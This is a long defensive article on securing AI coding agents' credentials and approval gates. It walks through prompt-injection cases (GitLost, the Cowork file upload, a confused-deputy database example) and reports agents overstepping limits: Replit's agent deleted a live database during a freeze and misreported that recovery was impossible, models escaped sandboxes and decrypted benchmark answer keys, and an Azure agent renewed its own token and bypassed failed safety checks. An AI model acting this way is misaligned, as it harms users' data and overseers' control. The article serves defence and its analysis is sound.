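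Short lifetimes are much more effective against old leaks. The five minutes began when the agent started its search, and the secret may have been public long before then. Help Net Security reports that more than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. In a controlled test, GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a repository with nine planted credentials. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including a key that had been deleted in the next change, because git keeps earlier versions. One-hour tokens in the same places would almost certainly have expired.

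An expiry time also doesn't protect other secrets that a thief collects using the credential. If a five-minute token opens a vault containing a long-lived database password, the thief can copy the password and use it after the token expires. GitGuardian advises checking for new keys, accounts and permissions after replacing a leaked credential, since the thief may have created another way in.

The case also shows why a vault isn't necessarily a broker. A vault of this kind gives a secret's value to any program with the right identity, and the attacker's agent had a valid one. A broker that only performed actions could still have performed harmful ones for the attacker, but it wouldn't have given the attacker secrets to use elsewhere.

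Tying the application secret to a particular machine would have stopped the attacker from logging in with a copy from GitHub. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them. With a managed identity, the cloud platform authenticates the program, so developers have no secret to paste into their code, which would have prevented the leak that started the attack. But code on a machine with a managed identity can normally request a token from the platform, so an operator who runs a coding agent there has to block those requests or give the identity very few permissions.

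### Where proxies go wrong

In his interview, Thakker describes four common mistakes with credential proxies:

- **The proxy adds a credential to any request.** A hijacked agent can then get it to make harmful requests with its own authority. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and the next section covers the problem.
- **The proxy passes the caller's token along to other services.** Each service that receives the token is another place to steal it.
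- **All agents share one credential behind the proxy.** The logs of the service they contact can't then show which agent did what.
- **The vault is on the same host as the agent.** Thakker says this "hasn't protected the secret, only moved it".

CapSeal's design addresses the first three fairly well because CapSeal limits requests, makes the outside connection itself, and records each session. Help Net Security also quotes Thakker's advice that an agent working for a particular person should have its own identity, that each request should also carry the person's identity, and that the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. This would help with the weakness in Managed Agents' vault that lets an engineer use a colleague's token.

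The fourth mistake is a harder problem for CapSeal because its broker runs on the agent's machine. Jin and colleagues exclude from their threat model attackers with root access (full administrator rights), who could read the key from the broker's memory or replace the broker with another program. The researchers suggest moving the broker into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the operating system can't read, but the prototype doesn't do this.

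Thakker's criticism is a little too broad, since a separate account or a virtual machine can put a barrier between two programs on one host. Terok's vault, for example, is on the host, but the agent is confined to a container. The protection is only as strong as the barrier, and Depi's researchers found a way through one on the Codex runner. On a developer's laptop where the agent can become administrator without a password, a local broker protects very little. An operator who can put the broker on another machine doesn't have to judge how strong the barrier is.

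### Jake Gold's case for trusting the agent

Some experienced engineers think hiding credentials from agents is the wrong place to put the effort. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026), a developer with decades of experience running servers and building networks explains why he gives his agents SSH keys, his email password and access to production. With that access, they can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which would take much longer if he did each step himself. He compares this to giving an inexperienced colleague the access needed for the job, knowing the colleague might fall for a phishing email.

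Gold keeps the secrets in a vault, and his agents' commands fetch them by name, so the values normally stay out of the prompt. But he says the agents can read the values if they need to, so the vault mainly prevents accidents. He also acknowledges that his set-up has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. He relies on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI to recognise malicious instructions, and says he wouldn't have given older models this much access.

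*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming and finds that most defences rely on the model's judgement. It lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research problems.

Gold limits his argument to agents working on his own trusted code, and says that opening a random GitHub project with this much access would be a very bad idea. This limit excludes much of the danger in the attacks described earlier, most of which began with text from an outsider. His choice is easier to defend for one expert watching his own systems than for a company whose agents start whenever a stranger posts an issue. He reports no tests of how his agents respond to an attack, and his evidence that models have improved comes mainly from Anthropic.

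Gold's best argument is that an agent with a root shell on the production server can delete everything there even if it never sees his SSH key. He accepts that a proxy makes access easier to limit, revoke and record, but he thinks people exaggerate the benefit of merely hiding credentials.

A broker that gives the agent a root shell offers almost no protection against the agent deleting data, but it would make it harder for a thief to copy the key and return after the team has restored its backups. A broker with narrow permissions could also prevent the deletion, but somebody has to choose those permissions in advance. This is easy when the task is opening a pull request, but difficult for an unfamiliar outage, where the agent may need a command that nobody thought of. A team could let the agent read any log through the broker and deploy only changes that a colleague has approved, and keep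 the root shell for its engineers.

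## What a separated agent can still be tricked into doing

As Gold's example of the root shell suggests, possessing a credential is different from having its authority. An agent possesses a credential if it can read the value, and has the credential's authority if it can get the actions it permits carried out, whoever holds the value. Moving a key into a broker stops the agent from reading it, but the agent keeps some of the key's authority because it needs that to do its work.

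### The wrong rows

Suppose a company's agent is fixing an invoicing bug. A customer has reported in a public issue that an invoice total is wrong, and the agent needs that customer's orders from the production database to reproduce the error. A broker holds the database password. It accepts only read-only queries, runs them and returns the rows.

A stranger then posts a comment on the issue that tricks the agent into requesting every other customer's orders and including them in its pull request as test data. The request passes the broker's checks because it comes from a genuine session and only reads data. The customers' orders are now public, even though the password never left the broker.

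The broker here is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else. The stranger has no right to read the database but can reach it through the broker, which has that right and acts for an agent that acts on the stranger's text. The broker can't easily detect the trick, because the right query and the wrong one come from the same session in the same form, and it isn't told which customer the task concerns.

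Bouras and colleagues find the same problem inside the harness, which has the user's privileges but lets the model choose which files to act on and which commands to run. They call this ambient authority, meaning that an agent can act on a resource just by naming it.

Separation still leaves the company better off, because an attacker who tricks the agent gets only what the broker will return during that run. But if one run can return the whole table of orders, separation does little to protect customers' order data.

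### Files that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and restricts which outside addresses its virtual machine can contact (egress control). The permitted addresses have to include Anthropic's API, the service programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it.

Anthropic describes an attack that someone outside the company reported. A malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account through the API's file-storage function. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic let the request through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

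The attacker supplied a credential rather than stealing one, and the files went to the account that credential belonged to. Keeping the user's credentials in the keychain made no difference, because the upload didn't use them.

Anthropic concluded that permitting an address is better understood as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function available there. It had previously thought of its list of permitted addresses as a filter on destinations. Permitting the Anthropic API so that Claude could run also permitted uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. Permitting any storage service or code host where an attacker can open an account presumably creates the same risk.

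Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. It rejects a request with an attacker's key, even if the address is right. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin is clear there, whereas Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But the proxy runs beside the code whose requests it checks, so it works only as long as that code can't alter or bypass it.

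### GitLost

Sasi Levi, research lead at Noma Security, published *GitLost* on 6 July 2026. It describes a leak from GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team write an automated job in plain English and have an agent carry it out. GitHub (2026) had announced the feature's public preview on 11 June in a post that described its safeguards under the subheading "Security-first by design".

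According to GitHub's documentation, credentials stay outside the agent's runtime, the agent runs behind a firewall, and workflows have read-only access to a repository unless the team grants more. The agent can only propose comments and pull requests, and GitHub scans each proposal before posting it.

Noma tested a workflow on its own repositories in which assigning an issue prompted an agent to read the issue's title and text and reply in a public comment. The agent could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Levi's issue looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting, and one of its requests was a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and put its contents in the public reply.

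An attacker would only need to open such an issue and wait for a person or an automated process to assign it. Levi says other triggers worked too.

GitHub's guardrails stopped some versions of the request, but adding one connecting word got the agent to comply. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that the word made the request look like part of the existing task. The article calls the agent Copilot, but the configuration reproduced in mcp.directory's *GitLost* specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

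Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, overstates the effect of this word by writing that it bypassed all of GitHub's defences. The access token remained read-only and stayed in a separate container, and the firewall had to let the agent work with GitHub. These defences prevent token theft, unwanted changes and connections to unknown servers, none of which the attack needed. Only the guardrails that judge text could have stopped the attack. mcp.directory notes that the configuration limited the agent to adding a comment but did not restrict what the comment could contain.

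Several developers objected that Noma itself had caused the problem. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* confirms that by default the agent can read only the current repository and public ones, and that a team has to configure extra authorisation for other private ones. Noma had supplied a token with that wider access, although GitHub advises including as few repositories as possible. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that the question is how many organisations have a similar set-up.

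Noma didn't show that a stranger can read private code in every organisation that uses the feature, and nobody has published a count of how many are exposed. But using one token for the whole organisation is convenient, and a team that trusted the guardrails might well have thought it safe.

Accounts of GitHub's response conflict. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub hadn't replied to questions from The Register and hadn't added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to the documentation. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's blog post, says that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma considers the design flaw still present. Cross wrote in late August that GitHub had patched the vulnerability, but didn't describe the patch. A team that uses the feature should check its own tokens rather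 than assume that GitHub has removed the risk.

Willison had described the same pattern in May 2025 in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server. The agent in Noma's test read the private file through the same server software.

### Egress control and read-only access

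Some of the usual remedies were already in place in these two cases:

| Remedy | Cowork file leak | GitLost |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting only listed addresses | In place, but the upload went to a listed address | In place, but the reply went through GitHub |
| Read-only access | No help, since Claude only had to read the files | In place, but reading was enough |
| Narrower permissions | A smaller folder would have exposed fewer files | A token for one repository would have prevented the leak |
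| Keeping strangers' text away from private data | Difficult, since the malicious file was in the same folder | Would have prevented the leak |

Egress control is still worth having. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, it would have blocked the upload, which went to an outside address the agent had no need to contact. It works less well when the attacker can use the same service as the agent, and a coding agent nearly always needs a service that publishes text.

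An operator can improve on a list of addresses by also limiting functions and accounts, as Anthropic did for its API. It can also base the rule on what the agent has already read. For example, the harness could refuse to let a run post in a public repository once it has opened a private one. The harness wouldn't have to recognise private code in a comment, but it would also block a harmless reply from an agent that had consulted a private document to answer a public question. Bouras and colleagues cite a research system, Fides, that tracks confidentiality in a similar way, by labelling data and following the labels as the data moves.

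Read-only access protects data from changes. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production, which is sensible if the main worry is damage. But read-only access doesn't protect the customers in the invoice example, whose orders leaked through a read-only query.

### How much a narrow permission protects

Narrower permissions would have prevented GitLost. GitHub's settings let a team restrict an agent to named repositories or to the current one, and the server then refuses requests for any others, even if an issue tricks the agent into making them. For the invoice bug, the operator could limit the session to one customer's rows, but a trusted person or program has to choose the customer. If the agent takes the name from the issue, the stranger who wrote the issue can choose it.

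In Managed Agents, Anthropic didn't want to depend on narrow permissions, because a more capable Claude might find harmful uses for a limited token. Anthropic reports that, without any planted instructions, its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking so that they could decrypt its answer key. A capable model may find uses for a permission that the person who approved it didn't think of. RyotaK had already shown how an attacker could gain control of an agent through the seemingly modest permission to edit issues.

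Narrow permissions still limit the damage, because GitHub's server rejects a token for one repository if the agent tries to use it on another. That limit fails if a permitted action leads to a stronger credential, as in the Codex chain, where write access to a cache could have led to the right to publish. Operators therefore have to check both the token's own permissions and what other jobs do with anything the agent can write.

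Anthropic's argument is also about tokens that an attacker might steal from the sandbox, and its remedy is to keep them out of it. A hijacked Claude can still make requests through the proxy with whatever permissions the token has, so narrowing those permissions becomes more useful once the token is out of reach. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since it says it aims to cap the "blast radius", the most damage a failure could do, and gives Cowork's virtual machine a token with reduced permissions.

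### Keeping strangers' text away from private data

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the fault as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from. One remedy is to use separate runs, so that a run anyone can trigger has access only to public material, and a run that can read private repositories takes instructions only from colleagues. GitHub also has a setting that hides from the agent any content written by people who aren't sufficiently trusted.

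A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory suggested never giving an agent a permission that the person using it lacks. A stranger who can't read a private repository then can't get an agent to read it for them. This rule doesn't cover a maintainer who asks an agent to deal with a stranger's issue, because the agent would have the maintainer's permissions while reading the stranger's text.

Separate runs are awkward when a task needs both untrusted and private material. For example, a public bug report may concern code that depends on a private library. One run could read the report and pass a summary to another that can open the library, but whoever wrote the report may have influenced the summary. Anthropic recommends passing structured facts instead of raw text, and warns against trusting another agent's output more than other tool output just because it comes from inside the system.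 In Novee's attack on Codex, the classification passed between the agents was harmless, but the attacker's instructions got through in a file both agents could use.

Planted text can also outlast the run that read it. Anthropic expects this to become a larger problem as agents keep more notes, instruction files and working folders between sessions. If a run that reads public issues can write to an agent's memory, a later run with private access will load whatever the first run wrote.

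The private run's output needs limits too. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) summarises Noma's advice, which includes limiting what agents can disclose publicly, especially when they respond to issues. A team can do this by having a person approve each comment, though this makes the process less automated.

### CapScope

A team that narrows permissions by hand has to know what each task will need. CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues describe in a paper for an October 2026 workshop, tries to work this out automatically before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. It ties permissions to each agent's session, so text the agent reads later can influence its requests but can't expand its permissions.

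First, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed set of permissions, called the ceiling. The harness keeps the ceiling outside the prompt, so the agent's model can't alter it.

Each permission is a pair, Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is the effect (reading files, writing files or running commands) and φ is a test on the details of the call, such as whether a file is inside the source folder. The harness carries out a call only if the agent's session holds a permission with the same effect and the call passes that permission's test. For files, the harness first works out the real location, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. For compound commands, it checks each part separately.

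When the main agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. The harness grants Cap[*e*, φ′] only if the ceiling contains a Cap[*e*, φ] where every call that passes φ′ also passes φ. The main agent can therefore delegate permission to write one file if the ceiling covers the whole folder, but it can't turn permission for one file into permission for the folder.

In the login module example, one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source. The planted notice about the signing key appears in the test output, so the sub-agent that runs the tests reads it and tries to change the key. Its session has no write permission, so the harness blocks the change. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed it, because the repair requires writing to the source folder.

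The small trial mentioned earlier, with five Python repair tasks and text planted in five places, also tested CapScope. The researchers ran every combination of task and location three times under each of four permission schemes, for a total of 300 runs, using the model qwen3.5-flash. An attack counted as successful if it left a mark on the disk that a normal repair would never produce.

| Permission scheme | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
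|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the planted instructions were for ordinary project work, such as writing a file or running one of the project's tools. Under CapScope, the model attempted the planted action in 34 of 75 runs, but the harness let it through in only three. All three began with text in the instruction file that the harness loads automatically. According to the researchers, such attacks can succeed when a sub-agent's permissions are broader than its job requires, or when planted text influences which permissions the main agent passes on.

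CapScope completed as many repairs as the single task policy but took much longer on average. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which pulled the mean well above the median of 208 seconds. Many of the hijacked agents also kept retrying after a refusal.

These results are encouraging for preventing unwanted actions, though they come from one model and five simple bugs. They are much weaker evidence about leaks like GitLost, because the planted text never tried to send private data anywhere. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope doesn't protect confidentiality, because an agent can copy the contents of a file it is allowed to read into one it is allowed to write. Search commands can also look outside the folders an agent has permission to read, and a permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains, so CapScope still needs a sandbox around it.

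It also depends on a trustworthy request. The researchers assume that a developer starts the session. If a public issue starts it and the harness treats the issue's text as the request, a stranger helps set the upper limit on the agent's permissions. The operator of such a workflow would have to base the permissions on the team's own instructions.

A permission ceiling can also be too low. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the prediction omitted permission to edit the source file containing the bug. CapScope can then ask the user to approve one extra permission, but the researchers turned this option off for the tests.

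## How approval gates for sensitive resources are built

An approval gate is a check outside the agent that holds an action until a person or a fixed policy allows it. Even a team that carefully limits an agent's permissions will sometimes have to decide during a task whether to allow more. CapScope can refer that decision to the user, and many products prompt the user before a deployment or deletion. A rule is only an instruction, rather than a gate, if the agent could complete the action without permission.

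### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's posts, that the app was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

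The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration but held real data, and he lost about 100 hours of work. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour even when it is false.

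Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so an agent working on a draft of the app could delete live data. The freeze seems to have existed only as a written instruction to the model.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The Stack quotes him as saying that Replit started over the weekend to give every app separate development and production databases, to prevent such a deletion "categorically". According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the production database, but for most apps it can read live data through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the development database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app.

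With this separation, an agent that ignored a code freeze still couldn't delete live records directly. It could still read them, so the separation doesn't prevent the kind of leak described in the previous section. Publishing a bad structural change could also destroy data, so that step needs its own gate.

A permission prompt in a coding agent's harness is a stronger safeguard than an instruction but a weaker one than a separate database. The prompt is a gate because the harness holds the command until the user answers. But if the agent's code runs on the same machine as the harness, it may be able to alter, stop or bypass the check. In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker therefore includes a rule that the agent can't change its own policy or configuration.

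### Approving an action or releasing a credential

An approval gate may permit a single operation, such as adding a column to a table, or it may release a credential, such as a password or token, to a program. The program can then do anything the credential permits for as long as the credential works. A reviewer looking at an "Approve" button may not know which of the two they are approving.

A team can store secrets in a GitHub deployment environment, such as one called "production", and require a reviewer to approve jobs that use it. According to GitHub's current documentation, *Deployments and environments*, a job can't access the environment's secrets until that approval is given. This is a proper gate because GitHub withholds the secrets whatever the agent does.

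Once the reviewer approves a job, any code in it can reach every secret the job uses. Suppose a deployment job installs the project's packages, has a coding agent write the release notes, and then updates the production database. The reviewer intends to approve the database update, but the job now holds the database password. A malicious package or a hijacked agent could take it from the runner's memory, even if the workflow passes the password only to the last step.

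The team can reduce this risk by keeping only a trusted program and a fixed script in the job that needs approval. Everything else would move to an earlier job that has no production secrets, and the later job would run nothing that the earlier one could have altered.

Several details of GitHub's rules are easy to miss:

- On the Free, Pro and Team plans, a team can require reviewers only for public repositories. A company on the Team plan can store environment secrets for a private repository but can't hold them for review.
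- A team can restrict an environment to protected branches. If no branch in the repository has protection rules, this setting lets every branch deploy.
- On runners that a team operates itself, jobs don't run in an isolated container. GitHub advises treating environment secrets there with the same level of security as other repository secrets.

People can also release a credential without seeing an approval screen. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. When its short-lived GitHub token expired, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved a new access token and a refresh token to its disk. The researcher may have thought they were helping with one pull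 request, but the refresh token let the agent renew its access. Microsoft now issues and renews credentials outside the agent's virtual machine.

### A gate for one database migration

A team can approve an agent's actions without releasing a credential to it by keeping the credential in a broker, which holds risky requests until they are approved. Suppose the agent working on the invoicing bug finds that the "total" column in the orders table contains the price before tax, and proposes renaming it "total_before_tax". This change to the database's structure, called a migration, would run on the live database.

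The company has to classify the database before the agent requests anything. The broker's configuration marks the orders database as production and lists the kinds of change that could damage it. Replit's documentation has a useful list of changes that need care:

- removing columns or tables that still contain data
- changing a column's data type
- adding a required field with no default value to a table that already has rows
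- renaming a table or column
- requiring values to be unique when existing rows may contain duplicates

The agent shouldn't decide which resources are sensitive, because it may not know what it is working on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. Anthropic's internal log of incidents with its agents includes attempts to run migrations on a production database.

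The agent then submits a typed request, which has fixed fields instead of a free-form command. For this migration, the fields would include:

- the database
- the kind of change
- the complete script
- the version of the table structure that the script expects

The broker adds the identity of the session and of whoever started it, because a hijacked agent could falsify both. It also checks that the script does only what the request describes.

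Next, the broker applies the company's policy to decide whether to allow the request, deny it or ask a person to approve it. Azure SRE Agent currently uses a simple policy that allows reads, holds writes for approval and blocks deletions. The company might allow a rename on a test database, require approval for one in production, and deny any request to delete the orders table. If a request matches no rule, the broker should deny it or ask a person.

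The broker's policy must also decide whether a request needs approval. In CapSeal's SSH example, the agent's request includes a field for extra approval, set to "None", but Jin and colleagues leave the decision to the policy. If the broker accepted the field's value, a hijacked agent could exempt itself from review.

### What the reviewer sees

Software that generates database migrations often compares the old structure with the new one, so it can treat a renamed column as one deleted column and one new, empty column. Replit's documentation warns that the data is lost if the user doesn't confirm a rename when publishing. If the agent's script has the same fault, a reviewer who reads only its summary will see a harmless rename and approve the loss of the column's data.

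The gate should show the reviewer what the script does. The broker can run it on a recent copy of the production database and report, for example, that 48,000 orders had a total before the migration and none do afterwards. The copy contains real customer data, so the agent shouldn't have access to it. Replit does much of this when a user publishes an app. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

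Microsoft concludes that a reviewer should approve an operation together with its target and the evidence for it. The command to restart an unresponsive test machine, which is routine, may look the same as the command to restart a machine that other production systems depend on, which could cause an outage. For the migration, the evidence would include the results from the copy, the age of the copy, and confirmation of a recent backup. The reviewer should also see that the task began with a public issue, because a stranger's text may have influenced the script.

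The agent's own explanation can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic found a similar risk with the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in automatic mode, so it removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input to keep them from causing a bad decision. A human reviewer will probably want an explanation, but the gate can show the action's measured effect first and label the explanation as the agent's.

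### When the request changes after approval

Suppose the reviewer notices the missing totals, the agent corrects the script, and the reviewer approves "migration 42 on the orders database". The agent can still edit the script file. Before the broker runs it, the agent reads a planted comment and adds a line that deletes all cancelled orders. The broker finds an approval for migration 42, opens the file and runs the new version. The records show an approved migration, although nobody approved the deletion.

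A gate can prevent this by tying the approval to a hash of the exact request. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same value. When the agent submits its request *r*, the broker calculates

*h* = H(*r*),

where H is the hash function and *r* includes the whole script. The reviewer's approval names *h*, an expiry time and a number that the broker will accept only once. Just before execution, the broker calculates the hash of the request it is about to carry out, *r*′. It continues only if H(*r*′) = *h*, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it before. The extra line changes the hash, so the broker refuses to run the script.

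The hash has to cover everything that determines what the script does. If the script loads another file or downloads a package, someone could change that file or package without changing the hash. The company can avoid this by accepting only self-contained scripts. The broker should also save the request when it arrives, show the reviewer that saved copy and execute the same copy.

| What happens after approval | What the broker does |
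|---|---|
| The agent edits the script | Refuses, because the hash is different |
| The agent names another database | Refuses, because the hash is different |
| The agent submits the request again after it has run | Refuses, because the approval has been used |
| The agent waits until the following week | Refuses, because the approval has expired |
| A colleague changes the orders table | Has to check the table, because the hash is the same |

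A hash can't show whether the database has changed since the review, so just before running the script, the broker has to compare the table's structure with the version in the request and repeat its safety checks. If the connection fails during the migration, the broker should find out how much of the migration took effect before anyone tries again. A second attempt would need a new approval.

Azure SRE Agent similarly gives the agent's programs a stand-in for the credential that works for only one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. An agent with permission to push one branch therefore can't reuse that permission to change another repository. Tying an approval to a script's hash also records that a person agreed to that particular script.

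An approval gate doesn't help if the agent can approve its own requests. An agent that runs on the reviewer's laptop, under the reviewer's account, might be able to use a saved login to the approval page. That login is one of the most valuable credentials on the machine. Requiring the reviewer to touch a physical security key for each approval would make self-approval much harder.

### When the gate is unavailable

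The broker should refuse the request if the policy service, the approval page or one of the safety checks is unavailable. Microsoft learned this from an agent that had to complete five safety checks before it could shut down and release a virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed with two checks left. The agent matched this to a case in its memory where releasing the machine had been safe, and went ahead. It had valid permission, and no attacker was involved.

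The agent acted through a path that the approval policy didn't cover. Microsoft reports another gap, since closed, in which an agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. For the migration, the company has to make sure the broker is the only route from the agent to a database account that can change the orders table. Otherwise, the agent could bypass the gate without breaking any of the gate's rules.

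Claude Code's automatic mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without a user interface, the harness ends the process instead. An unattended runner should behave this way, because otherwise the agent could keep trying.

Refusing the migration can do harm, especially if it would repair an outage that has also taken down the approval service. A company can keep an emergency route for engineers, with separate credentials and an alert to colleagues whenever someone uses it. GitHub lets administrators bypass an environment's protection rules by default, though a team can turn this off. A team that leaves it on should at least ensure that no agent runs with an administrator's login.

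### Approval fatigue

An approval gate that relies on a person works only if that person pays attention. Anthropic has published three figures about this that people often quote together, although they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 93% | The share of Claude Code's permission prompts that users approved | How many of the approved actions were harmful |
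| 84% | The reduction in prompts when Anthropic's staff used a sandbox | Whether the sandbox prevented harm, and whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully |
| About 83% | The share of overeager actions that automatic review caught | How often it catches rarer or more serious actions, including most kinds of change to production |

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were safe. Anthropic's better evidence of fatigue is the drop in attention mentioned earlier. The approval rate has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

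Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code shows 84% fewer permission prompts when it runs in its sandbox. This probably helps, because people who see fewer prompts are less likely to get into the habit of approving them. But the figure only counts interruptions, and a badly configured sandbox that exposed every secret on the machine could produce the same reduction.

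The 83% figure is based on only 52 actions. They came from real sessions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

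In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For a production gate, this is more worrying than the percentage of misses. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history. Tying approval to an exact request avoids this error, because a person has to agree to the action itself.

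In 2026, Anthropic compared people with the classifier. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

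This is strong evidence against asking people about every command. It applies less to a database owner who gets one migration request a week, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of these rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a user can prefer another approach. But the difference suggests that people read a proposal more carefully when it describes a meaningful piece of work, which is a good reason to ask for approval of a whole migration instead of each command in it.

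Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the gate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### How much to send for review

Microsoft argues that people should review irreversible, high-consequence actions, but that requiring approval for every meaningful action leaves a person operating the system "one click at a time". An agent can make hundreds of tool calls while investigating a single fault. It saves a person little work if they have to approve each call, but if they approve only the plan, everything the agent does afterward is unchecked.

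Microsoft is building an independent check that scores each action by its operation, target and evidence. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person to approve them. Microsoft says this is the least settled part of its design, and for now every change to production needs human approval.

The settings available to customers are looser. According to Microsoft's documentation on run modes, the agent as a whole starts in Review mode, in which it asks before changing Azure infrastructure. But incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, in which it acts immediately. The stricter rule in the August article may describe Microsoft's own use.

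The documentation recommends Review mode for production incidents and advises customers to start with it everywhere. After two to four weeks, they can switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to Autonomous mode. This is sensible if the reviewers have examined each request, but tired reviewers also approve consistently. Before removing a gate, a team should check whether past approvals were right, and could submit a few deliberately bad requests to see whether reviewers refuse them.

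Thakker argues for wider review. Under his policy, the agent may run a short list of approved commands and must ask before running anything else. A person must approve any new software dependency and any deployment, migration or deletion that affects shared systems. He also argues that an agent that has read untrusted content should need someone's approval to send data out or do anything consequential.

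That last rule matters because a harmful action may not look high-consequence. In GitLost, the harmful action was posting a comment. Azure SRE Agent's Review mode might not catch a similar action, because its approval buttons apply only to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to a chat without approval unless customers add separate controls.

Microsoft's principle works well only if "irreversible" includes publishing private data. A team can restore a deleted table from a backup, but it can't retract a customer list once strangers have seen it. Thakker's rule would require too many approvals for an agent that handles public issues, because such an agent reads untrusted content in every run. Someone would have to approve every comment and pull request, and would probably soon stop reading them closely.

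The evidence on approval fatigue favours having few gates, on production changes and on publication by agents that can read private data. A team can remove many other prompts by making the actions that trigger them safe. For example, an agent working on a disposable copy of the database can run any migration there without approval. A team can also delay permanent deletion so that it can be reversed, as Replit does by keeping a removed production database for seven days. An agent with no access to private data hardly needs approval to comment on public issues.

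### Who should approve

GitHub allows up to six users or teams as required reviewers, and approval from any one of them is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. This makes it easy to find a reviewer at any hour, but a large team on the list may include many people who have never worked on the database.

Azure SRE Agent has stricter rules. In an example from Microsoft's documentation on user roles, an engineer asks for a configuration fix, the agent drafts it, and a manager with the administrator role approves it before the agent carries it out. This stops users from making changes through the agent that their own permissions don't allow. The administrator role gives the manager authority to approve the fix, but it is little evidence that they understand the configuration.

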